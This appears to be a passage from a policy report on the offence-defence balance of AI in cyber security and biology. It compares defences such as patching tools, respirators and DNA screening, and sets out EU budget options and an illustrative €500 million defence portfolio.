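| Patched a flaw, kept services running and kept intruders out | 7 (15.2%) |

Defenders succeeded significantly more often than attackers when patching one flaw counted as success. When defenders also had to keep services running, the difference was no longer statistically significant, but 46 results are too few to rule out a real advantage for either side.

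The strictest measure also undercounts safe machines. Attackers failed to get into 33 of the 46, but the measure counted only seven as fully defended because the others lacked a patch or had an interruption in service. The most important finding for hospitals is that 14 of the 25 agents that successfully patched something failed to keep everything running. The developers of the software that ran the agents co-wrote the study, and they recommend that defenders adopt the software.

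The matches also left out the slowest part of real defence, which is getting a change approved and waiting for thousands of customers to install it. Each defending agent had full control of one machine and could change it immediately. The break-in rate is also far out of date, because Claude Sonnet 4 dates from May 2025.

A more recent test shows how much attackers' tools have improved. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that these two OpenAI models took over its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never taken over the network. The institute had hardened the network and not deliberately planted a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168.

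The institute had turned off the models' safeguards, and a set-up error gave the models extra access at the start. The test also had no active defenders, so it can't show what would happen if a security team or another AI were watching for intruders. It may therefore be a better guide to attacks on a small clinic, which often has nobody watching, than to attacks on a bank, which has a security team. The $168 price is low enough to make Murphy and Stone's argument more worrying.

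To measure the balance between offence and defence properly, researchers could give attackers and defenders equally strong models on a copy of a real hospital network, with hundreds of machines and the hospital's usual rules for approving changes. They could run the test for weeks and count the patient services that either side interrupts. The test would then include the delays that probably decide most real cases.

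### Why biology may favour attackers

There is less direct evidence on the balance between offence and defence in biology. Bengio and colleagues cite one study, *Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology* (2025) by Casey Aveggio and colleagues at RAND, that suggests attackers have the advantage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) gives two main reasons for the same view. Developing a treatment for an engineered pathogen takes longer than releasing the pathogen, and the pathogen copies itself in the meantime. Many natural viruses still have no cure after decades of research.

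Garfinkel and Dafoe left pathogens for future work, but their theory suggests that whether defence can outpace offence depends on the kind of defence. Extra investment eventually favours defenders if they can cover every route of attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt this is possible in missile defence, because a ship can't fill the air around it with interceptors without some of them colliding.

Vaccines probably have a similar limit. An attacker could choose from a vast number of possible viruses, while each vaccine protects against one virus or, at best, a group of related ones. Barriers to transmission, such as respirators, are more promising, because viruses have only a few ways of spreading between people. More spending by both sides could therefore favour attackers if defenders rely on vaccines alone, but favour defenders if they can also block the main routes of infection. The disappointing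 trials of air cleaning in care homes show that blocking these routes is still hard in real buildings.

### Laboratory skill and the uplift experiments

The main argument against expecting AI-enabled biological attacks soon is that instructions aren't enough. Murphy and Stone note that a criminal can launch a cyberattack from a laptop, while making a new bioweapon requires access to a laboratory, in person or remotely. Someone also has to keep cells alive, notice contamination and work out why an experiment failed. People usually learn these skills through practice, often alongside someone who already has them.

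Uplift experiments measure how much AI reduces this obstacle by comparing people who have access to a model with people who don't. The trial of 153 beginners that Sentinel Bio helped fund found no substantial gain overall, which supports the bottleneck argument. But the group with access did better on 16 of the 17 tasks.

If each task were an independent coin toss, one particular group would lead on at least 16 of 17 only about once in 7,000 trials. But the tasks weren't independent. The same people attempted many of them, so a slightly more talented group could have led on nearly all. The pattern is suggestive, but it is much weaker evidence than the calculation implies.

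Small gains on single tasks can also multiply into a larger gain in overall success that a trial is too small to detect. Suppose a project has ten steps and a beginner has a 50% chance of completing each. The chance of completing all ten is about 0.1%. If AI raises the chance at each step to 60%, the overall chance rises about sixfold, to 0.6%. In a trial of 153 people, probably nobody in either group would finish, so the researchers would see no difference. The increase would still matter if many people tried, or if one person could keep trying for years.

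Attackers could also be trained biologists, and one who lacks only one or two skills might gain more from a model than a beginner would. Models have improved since that trial, and RAND's test with a benchtop synthesiser suggests that they can do some of the design work, though an attacker would still have to do the laboratory work. Trials in which trained biologists use current models and work with harmless viruses would give better evidence of the present danger than another trial with beginners.

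The difficulty of laboratory work probably protects society from biological attacks today, but it may diminish faster than the obstacles that slow defenders. AI can help someone troubleshoot a failed experiment, and remote laboratories can do some of the work for them. But AI can't do much to shorten the months researchers must wait to learn whether a vaccine reduces illness.

### Four questions, ten defences

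There is now enough evidence to compare the main defences on the four tests set out at the start. The entries for adoption time are rough estimates.

| Defence | Does it help attackers too? | Who must adopt it? | How long does adoption take? | Does it work against unknown threats? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI that finds and patches flaws | Yes, it can find targets | Developers, then every user | Hours to write a patch, often months to install it | Yes, mostly for familiar kinds of flaw |
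| Restricted access to the strongest models | Less, while the restriction holds | AI companies and vetted defenders | Days to months | Yes, but the lead may last only about a year |
| Memory-safe languages | No | Software developers | Immediate for new code, longer for old code | Yes, for memory errors |
| Formal proof | Hardly | Developers of critical components | Years in the past, now falling | Yes, within the specification |
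| Post-quantum cryptography | Hardly | Software suppliers and device makers | Mostly done for web traffic, into the 2030s for devices | Only if the new mathematics holds |
| DNA synthesis screening | A little, if hazard lists leak | DNA suppliers and machine makers | Years, mostly to pass laws | Partly |
| Wastewater sequencing | No | Health and water authorities | Years for a national network | Yes, but less well for wholly new viruses |
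| Air filters and ultraviolet lamps | No | Owners of buildings | Weeks per building, years for a country | Yes, if airborne |
| Respirators | No | Governments and wearers | Days, if already in stock | Yes, if airborne |
| Vaccines and antiviral drugs | Some of the research could | Developers, regulators and the public | Months to years | Partly, for viruses related to known ones |

Memory-safe languages and stockpiled respirators come closest to passing all four tests. Neither gives attackers a useful tool, both work against threats nobody has identified, and a government can start on either without waiting for the whole country to agree.

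AI that finds software flaws is the hardest case because its value to defenders depends almost entirely on how quickly they fix those flaws. The same tool can favour defence at Mozilla and attack at a clinic that patches twice a year. *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1*, a critique of defensive acceleration, argues more generally that technologies don't have a fixed balance between offence and defence, and that a nominally defensive one, such as a system for shooting down nuclear missiles, can make war more likely. It still describes some defensive work on AI and biotechnology as very promising, if governments carry it out carefully and on a large enough scale.

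### The case for restricting dangerous capabilities

If defenders are slow to patch, governments might do better to keep dangerous capabilities away from attackers. In the example with 1,000 flaws, if both sides can find 90% of the flaws and defenders fix 40% of those they find, attackers can exploit 576. Perfect patching would reduce that to 90. Restricting attackers to weak tools that find only 10%, with patching as slow as before, would reduce it to 64. Withholding the strong tools from everyone would leave 96, even though defenders would also find only 10%.

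Restriction also requires only a handful of AI companies to act, whereas patching depends on millions of organisations, many of which have already been slow to do it. A company that withholds a model can still release it later, but it can't recall a model that people have downloaded.

*Superintelligence Strategy* turns this into a rule: spread dual-use technology widely if it favours defence, but not if it favours attack and could cause a catastrophe. It places many AI capabilities in biology and critical infrastructure in the second group. As a warning, it cites the Strategic Defense Initiative, the US Cold War plan to intercept nuclear missiles. Despite heavy spending, the United States never built a shield that could stop a full attack. The argument is strongest for engineered pandemics, because deaths are irreversible, whereas a hospital can restore lost files from a backup.

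Deaths in conflict show no clear long-run trend despite centuries of new weapons, so some people doubt that such drastic measures are necessary. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* argues that these deaths don't measure the offence-defence balance. Nuclear weapons, for example, are extremely hard to defend against, yet nobody has used one in war since 1945, partly because governments fear retaliation. A terrorist who expects to die or stay anonymous may not fear it.

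A better reply is that restrictions on software seldom last. The figure of 64 usable flaws holds only while attackers have weak tools. Once they catch up, perhaps within a year, the number returns to 576 if defenders have done nothing. If defenders have used the time to raise the share of flaws they fix from 40% to 80%, it rises only to 252. The benefit of a restriction in cyber security is therefore roughly the repairs that defenders make before it fails.

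Restriction also has drawbacks. It gives a few companies and governments power over who can defend themselves, as European users discovered when the US government cut off Mythos 5. In biology, it can slow the research that produces vaccines. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) quotes a RAND researcher, Guerra, who wants large new projects to produce the data needed to cure diseases, with tiered access to the small part most useful to attackers. Guerra is more worried about open tools and data from universities than about those from drug companies, which already keep much of their data private.

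Restrictions on physical materials in biology should remain effective for longer than restrictions in cyber security. A downloaded model can reach thousands of computers in a day, but someone who wants a dangerous virus still needs DNA, a live sample or a laboratory, and each gives a supplier a chance to refuse. Biological defences also take longer to build, so the extra time is more valuable. Restrictions on biological data fall between the two. Nobody can withdraw a dataset that laboratories around the world have already copied, but the organisers of a new project can decide who gets the riskiest results before producing any.

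## How Europe could pay: the funding models compared

Restricting dangerous tools gives defenders time to prepare patches, respirators and vaccines, but someone must fund that work. European governments have at least eight ways to do so. Several depend on the next seven-year EU budget, which EU leaders failed to agree on in November 2026. The budget figures below are for the EU. Britain would pay mostly from its own budget.

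### Matching the money to the problem

| Funding model | Problem it solves | Defence it suits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants | The work is clear, but nobody can sell the result | Open-source maintenance | The work stops when the grant ends |
| Prizes | Nobody knows which approach will work, but judges can test the results | Tools that patch software | Teams build for the contest instead of for users |
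| ARPA-style programmes | The goal is clear, but the route may change | Broad-spectrum antivirals, verified software | Nobody buys the result |
| Advance purchase | There are no customers until an outbreak | Vaccines | The funder promises too little to attract anyone, or far too much |
| Equity (buying shares) | A firm with likely customers lacks the capital to grow | Security software companies | Investors prefer what sells to what protects |
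| Joint procurement | Small buyers can't bargain, or bid against each other | Respirators, access to AI models | Buyers take years to agree on what they want |
| Legal duties | Firms don't bear the cost of the risks they create | DNA screening, security updates | Authorities don't enforce the law |
| Philanthropy | Public funders are slow or not interested | Wastewater sequencing | A few donors can leave suddenly |

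Prize funders pay only for success, so the entrants bear the cost of failure. If ten equally good teams compete for a single €10 million prize, each can expect to win €1 million on average. None should spend more than that, and a university group may not be able to risk even that much. DARPA reduced this problem by paying its finalists well before the final. Prizes also need a fair test. Organisers can plant flaws in software to test cyber defences, but they can't create a pandemic to test vaccines, so a promise to buy any vaccine that regulators approve is usually easier to judge.

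When the state buys equity in a company, it shares in the profits and can reinvest them. That works for a company selling security software to banks, but not for a volunteer who maintains a free software library. The company may also move abroad. CFG's *AI Preparedness* reports that about 30% of European "unicorns", start-ups worth more than $1 billion, did so between 2008 and 2021, mostly to the United States. A government that buys shares in a start-up to reduce its dependence on US suppliers could therefore see that start-up become a US company.

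Projects shared by several governments can take so long that the product is out of date when it arrives. Germany, France, Italy and Spain conceived the Eurodrone, a military drone, in 2014, and its planned release is now 2031. The French air force chief called it "yesterday's drone that we can get tomorrow" (Heinz and Batista Cabanas, *AI, drones, quantum*). Governments can avoid much of this delay by jointly buying products that already exist, such as respirators.

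Many defences need several funding models in turn. An antiviral might be developed in an ARPA-style contest, go through clinical trials on a grant and then need a buyer to commit to purchasing it. SPRIND's finalists are stuck between the contest and the trials. The funders could agree at the start which result would trigger the next payment and who would pay.

### The budget for 2028 to 2034

The largest potential source of new money is the European Competitiveness Fund, which the European Commission proposed in July 2025 to support four areas: clean technology, digital technology, health and biotechnology, and defence and space. Patching tools and antivirals would qualify, but they would compete for funding with batteries, computer chips and drones.

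The fund itself accounts for €234.3 billion, according to bst europe. The €409 billion often given in headlines is misleading because it includes about €175 billion for the next Horizon Europe, of which about €68 billion is for research that follows the fund's priorities.

Member states have since been cutting these figures. In June 2026 Cyprus, which then chaired their talks, proposed €224.8 billion for the Competitiveness Fund and €167.9 billion for Horizon Europe, according to Times Higher Education's *EU would ‘regret’ Horizon Europe budget cuts ‘for years’* (2026). On November 21 António Costa, who chairs the summits of EU leaders, proposed an even smaller budget. The Business Times' *EU leaders’ chair proposes new cuts to EU 2028-2034 budget draft* (2026) reports that most of the new cuts are to the Competitiveness Fund, defence and external spending. Origo's *204 milliárd eurós vágás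 az EU költségvetésében* (2026), citing Politico, puts the cut to competitiveness spending at €20 billion compared with Ireland's October draft.

These reports give amounts either in current prices, which include expected inflation, or in 2025 prices, which exclude it. For example, Costa's cut to the Commission's proposal is €204 billion in current prices and €180.6 billion in 2025 prices. The table uses 2025 prices, and most of its figures come from Libnanews' *EU budget*.

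| € billion, 2025 prices | Budget for 2021–2027 | Commission, July 2025 | Costa, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole EU budget | 1,270.5 | about 1,763 | 1,582.5 |
| Horizon Europe | 89.3 | 154.9 | 140.0 |

Horizon Europe would therefore still grow by 57%. Competitiveness spending would rise by 120% and defence by 232%, according to The Brussels Times' *Costa proposes EU funding shifts with spending hikes and revenue reforms*. But the European Parliament's negotiators rejected the plan as too small. They calculate that it equals 0.97% of the EU's national income, down from the 1.11% agreed in 2020 (The Brussels Times' *EU Parliament clashes with Council over budget cuts in long-term plan* (2026)). Their percentage excludes the cost of the EU's pandemic borrowing, which partly explains why the budget grows in euros but shrinks as a share of income.

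The leaders' summit on November 26 broke up early the next morning without a budget deal. Germany, the Netherlands and five other countries want deeper cuts, and refused to continue with talks in small groups, according to Report's *Boycott of negotiations, deep divisions* (2026). Another 17 countries want to protect money for farming and poorer regions. Leaders will try again on December 17, but Euronews' *What now for the EU budget after a chaotic, inconclusive summit?* (2026) reports serious doubt about a deal this year. All 27 governments must agree, and the Parliament must consent.

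Research money is especially at risk in budget talks. Science|Business' *Council budget proposal for the Framework Programme* explains that research money is politically easier to cut than farm or regional money because it guarantees no country a return. Funding for shared defences has the same weakness, since a patch to the open-source tool curl protects every member state but no minister can present it as money won for their own country. To protect this funding, the EU could reserve a share of research spending for defence-favouring technologies. Half a percent of Horizon Europe's €140 billion would provide €700 million, or €100 million a year over seven years.

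The new budget will probably come too late for the most urgent cyber work. It starts in January 2028, and if grants take up to eight months, as they do under Horizon Europe, few teams would have money before late that year. ENISA expects open-weight models to catch up well before then. Existing EU programmes and national budgets will have to pay for patching in the meantime. The new budget is better suited to slower work, such as antiviral drugs and permanent wastewater monitoring.

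### AGILE, the European Innovation Council and a new equity fund

In March 2026, the Commission also proposed a faster way to fund defence technology, with decisions taking months instead of years. AGILE, the Programme for Agile and Rapid Defence Innovation, would spend €115 million on 20 to 30 projects, most of which would receive €1 million to €5 million. According to Heinz and Batista Cabanas, a single company could apply without partners in other countries, and the EU could pay up to 100% of its eligible costs. The programme needs approval from the Parliament and member states, and the first calls are expected around 2027.

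AGILE could also pay companies for work they have already done. This would let a start-up begin before its grant arrives, but the EU might pay for work the company would have done anyway. AGILE's main limit for civilian defence is that projects must produce something armed forces can use within one to three years. A verified firewall for military bases could qualify and later protect power stations, but a tool for testing updates to hospital software probably wouldn't qualify.

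The European Innovation Council (EIC), the part of Horizon Europe that backs risky young companies, opened to dual-use technology in 2026. *EU innovation funding shifts gears, backs defence, dual-use tech development* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that firms whose products have both civilian and military uses can now apply for grants of up to €2.5 million and equity of up to €30 million. The EIC also launched a €100 million call to buy shares in defence companies, the first time an EU programme has done so directly. At the maximum of €30 million each, the call would fund only three companies. The EIC expects other investors to invest at least three to five times as much as it does, so the call favours firms that already look profitable.

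The opening could outlast the current budget, because the Commission's proposal for the next Horizon Europe, published by the Council of the EU, would also allow dual-use projects. However, "dual use" here means civilian and military use, so a project could qualify whether or not it helps defenders more than attackers. Software that breaks into phones could qualify as easily as software that protects them. After 2027, the EIC could usefully ask applicants who could misuse their product and who would have to install it. It could then release money in stages, as SPRIND does in its contests, and make later payments depend on tests by a hospital or water company.

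The European Commission wants a new European equity fund for much larger investments. In June 2026 it began consulting member states and the European Investment Bank Group about the fund, which would buy large stakes in companies working on frontier AI, clean energy, biotechnology and possibly defence. The Commission hopes that its participation would attract private investors, but it hasn't set the fund's size. The fund might back a vaccine manufacturer or an AI developer, but it wouldn't help pay for maintenance or stockpiles, which produce no profit to share.

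### Proposals from think tanks and donors

CFG's *AI Preparedness* recommends twenty policies, chosen from more than forty because they should be useful however AI develops. CFG tested them against five futures: slower progress, dominance by a few companies, a race between the United States and China, international cooperation, and AI that automates its own research. The six most urgent policies include AI-powered cyber defence for critical infrastructure and research on making open models harder to misuse. CFG also wants governments to hire AI experts at salaries close to those in industry and to create more ARPA-style agencies like SPRIND and ARIA.

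This method suits defensive technology, because a hospital with patched computers is safer in all five futures. But the ratings are judgements by CFG's own evaluators. CFG also warns against picking policies one by one, since many depend on each other, which makes the package harder to use for a government that can afford only part of it.

In earlier work, CFG estimated that ten technologies for the EU could avoid €150 billion a year in economic risk and add €460 billion to annual GDP in 2040. The first figure is more relevant to a funder who cares mainly about protection, because the second measures growth. Both come with the same caveats as CFG's estimate of lives saved.

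*Unlocking Public-Interest Research on Cyber-Capable AI* (2026), which the Paris Peace Forum wrote with the French AI safety centre CeSIA, examines the funding gap for independent research into what AI lets cyber attackers do. It draws on consultations with researchers and funders in ten countries. It found that donors interested in AI safety seldom fund cyber security research, while cyber security programmes seldom cover advanced AI. Researchers whose work falls between the two fields are told that it is too applied for a research grant and too immature for a deployment grant.

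The white paper estimates that philanthropists spend about $1 on AI safety and security research for every $400 the world invests in making AI more capable. Its own references suggest an even wider gap of at least 1,000 to one, with philanthropic spending at around $200 million a year and investment in capabilities at hundreds of billions. Both ratios show how small philanthropic funding is, but they leave out safety research by governments and AI companies.

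A few donors, mostly American and British, provide most of the philanthropic money:

- Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, had made about $330 million in AI-risk grants by 2023.
- The Hewlett Foundation gave $160 million to cyber security between 2014 and 2023. In July 2026 it pledged another $100 million over five years, with protecting critical infrastructure from AI-enabled threats as a priority.
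- The AI Safety Fund, which AI companies and philanthropists finance together, started with just over $10 million.

Foundations in continental Europe don't fund technical AI safety or security research on a large scale, and relying on a few donors abroad is risky. A fund financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX committed about $30 million to AI safety projects in nine months. When FTX collapsed in 2022, the fund disappeared and its grantees suddenly lost their support. Public money doesn't automatically fill the gap. Italy set aside up to €1 billion for AI and cyber security in 2025, but that money goes to companies through venture capital, not to open research.

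Even private donors can be slow. One American donor told the Paris Peace Forum that five months from call to payment was the best case. The UK's AI Security Institute estimates that the length of cyber tasks AI can complete alone was doubling every 4.7 months in early 2026. At that rate, task length would double while the donor processed the grant and more than triple during Horizon Europe's eight-month grant process.

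The white paper describes several ways to improve grant decisions. Reviewers often disagree about a proposal almost as much as if they had scored it at random, so ranking the good applications precisely may waste time. Germany's Volkswagen Foundation has tried drawing lots among applications that pass a quality threshold. Other funders reserve a fixed share for risky ideas, or treat strong disagreement between reviewers as a sign of promise. A European cyber fund could try a lottery for small grants and compare the results with those of grants chosen by a panel.

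The Paris Peace Forum wants funders and researchers to agree on a shared list of priorities, and planned to present a first version at its November 2026 meeting. The white paper doesn't ask for a specific sum. Coordination would cost little, but it would help most if some funders also committed money to the work that currently falls between the two fields.

### Build a European model, buy access or fix the software

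The most expensive decision is whether Europe should build its own frontier models. The Commission thinks it must. In its July action plan, it warns that without them Europe will remain a "vulnerable user" of systems that others can switch off. It also argues that the technology matters for the economy and defence, and that not building the models does more harm each year as Europe falls further behind. Building them would cost hundreds of billions of euros, and public budgets could cover only part of that.

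CFG supports a version of this idea, a jointly governed "CERN for AI" (named after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva) that would train models and do safety research with partners such as Britain, Canada and Japan. CFG estimates that one training run for a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars and could cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Both amounts are far below the Commission's figure, but a developer must also pay for data centres, staff, failed experiments and, soon afterwards, a better model.

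Even €200 billion, the low end of "hundreds of billions", would take up 85% of the Competitiveness Fund that the Commission originally proposed, so most of the money would have to come from private investors. So far, they have mostly invested elsewhere. According to CFG, Europe hosts 5% of the world's AI computing power, and European companies attracted 6% of global venture capital for AI start-ups in 2023. Even after spending the money, Europe could still have a weaker model than the ones American companies sell.

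Buying access costs much less and gives defenders the strongest available models now. The Commission's planned Blueprint and joint purchasing might improve the terms, but they can't prevent another interruption like that of Mythos 5. The US government might also have the most reason to reserve the best models for Americans during an emergency.

The cheapest option is to concentrate on fixing software with existing models, including open-weight ones. A finished patch keeps working no matter who controls the model used to help write it. Keeping up with the open-source flaws that Anthropic reports would cost about €5 million to €13 million a year. The Commission agrees that existing models can already strengthen Europe's defences. But this option leaves Europe dependent on others for the next generation of models, and attackers with better models may find flaws that European defenders can't.

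For cyber security alone, fixing software should come first. Maintainers already receive several times more reports than they can handle, so a European model that found more flaws would mainly add to the backlog. Governments could prepare for losing access to foreign models by keeping open-weight models ready on European computers and having hospitals and utilities practise with them. The Commission already aims to provide computing time for this kind of use. Spending hundreds of billions on a European model would therefore have to be justified mainly by its value to the economy, military defence and political independence.

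Three developments would strengthen the cyber case for building:

- Developers stop releasing strong open-weight models, which would remove the cheap fallback.
- The US government cuts off access often, or for months at a time.
- Patching becomes so fast that finding flaws is once again the slow part.

### One way to spend €500 million

Suppose a group of European governments has €500 million to spend over four years from 2027, on top of existing programmes. That is about €1.10 for each person in the EU. The portfolio below assumes that an engineer costs €100,000 a year, a hospital technician costs €80,000 a year, and a dollar equals a euro. It favours work that is useful even if AI progress slows. The sums are illustrative, and several are rough guesses.

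| Item | Funding model | € million | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers for open-source projects | Grants | 120 | Twice the cost of fixing the flaws Anthropic reports, at a week per fix |
| 250 technicians shared by 1,000 small hospitals | Grants | 80 | Four years' pay |
| Contest for testing and installing patches | Prize | 40 | Somewhat more than DARPA's prize money |
| Tests and specifications for old, critical software | ARPA-style | 30 | Less than half the budget of ARIA's Safeguarded AI |
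| Reusable respirators for two million essential workers | Joint procurement | 75 | €60 million to buy them, €15 million for storage and filters |
| Early trials and stored doses of experimental vaccines | Grants | 50 | About five vaccines, at CEPI's price for Oxford's |
| Two-year wastewater trial in ten cities | Grants | 30 | €1 million per city a year, plus €10 million for analysis |
| Clean-air trials in care homes and schools | Grants | 20 | Two trials at €10 million each |
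| Shared expert review of DNA orders, and benchtop security | Grants | 15 | 30 reviewers for four years, plus €3 million for research |
| Reserve | Decided after two years | 40 | |

More than half of the money goes to cyber security, because attacks are already happening and patching is measurably too slow. Handling four years of Anthropic's reports and the existing backlog would cost an estimated €60 million or so. The open-source budget is double that, because other companies report flaws too, and would pay for 300 engineers. Projects couldn't absorb them all at once, so the fund should hire gradually and offer paid contracts to existing maintainers first.

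The hospital technicians would cost €20,000 per hospital each year. If a serious cyberattack costs a small hospital €2 million, the technicians would pay for themselves by reducing the yearly chance of an attack by one percentage point. The contest would speed up their work. Teams would receive half of its prize money only after hospitals or utilities had installed the patches without losing services.

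Respirators are worth buying even if a severe pandemic is unlikely. Suppose that they last ten years with new filters and that keeping two million essential workers at their jobs would avoid €10 billion in losses. The €75 million is then well spent if the chance of such a pandemic within those ten years is above 0.75%.

The portfolio leaves out anything that could use up the whole €500 million budget. A promise to buy a vaccine for €300 million would take 60% of it, and the full budget would cover only 0.25% of the €200 billion low-end cost of a European frontier model. Equity is also left out, because promising companies can apply to the EIC. Some of the most useful measures need almost no money, such as making DNA screening a condition of Horizon Europe grants and requiring post-quantum signatures in public purchasing.

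A funder who worries mostly about rare catastrophes should move money from cyber security to biology. For example, cutting the open-source item to €60 million and dropping the old-software item would free €90 million, enough to buy respirators for another two million workers and fund one or two more vaccines. A funder who expects AI to automate most patching within two years should spend less on engineers but keep the technicians, because someone will still have to check that the patched machines work.

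After two years, the governments should use the results to reassign the reserve and any unspent money. If the clean-air trials reduced infections, the reserve could start to fund equipment for care homes. If the sewage trial detected outbreaks no earlier than hospitals did, the money for expanding it should go elsewhere. If Europe had lost access to American models again, the reserve could pay for computing time to run open-weight ones.
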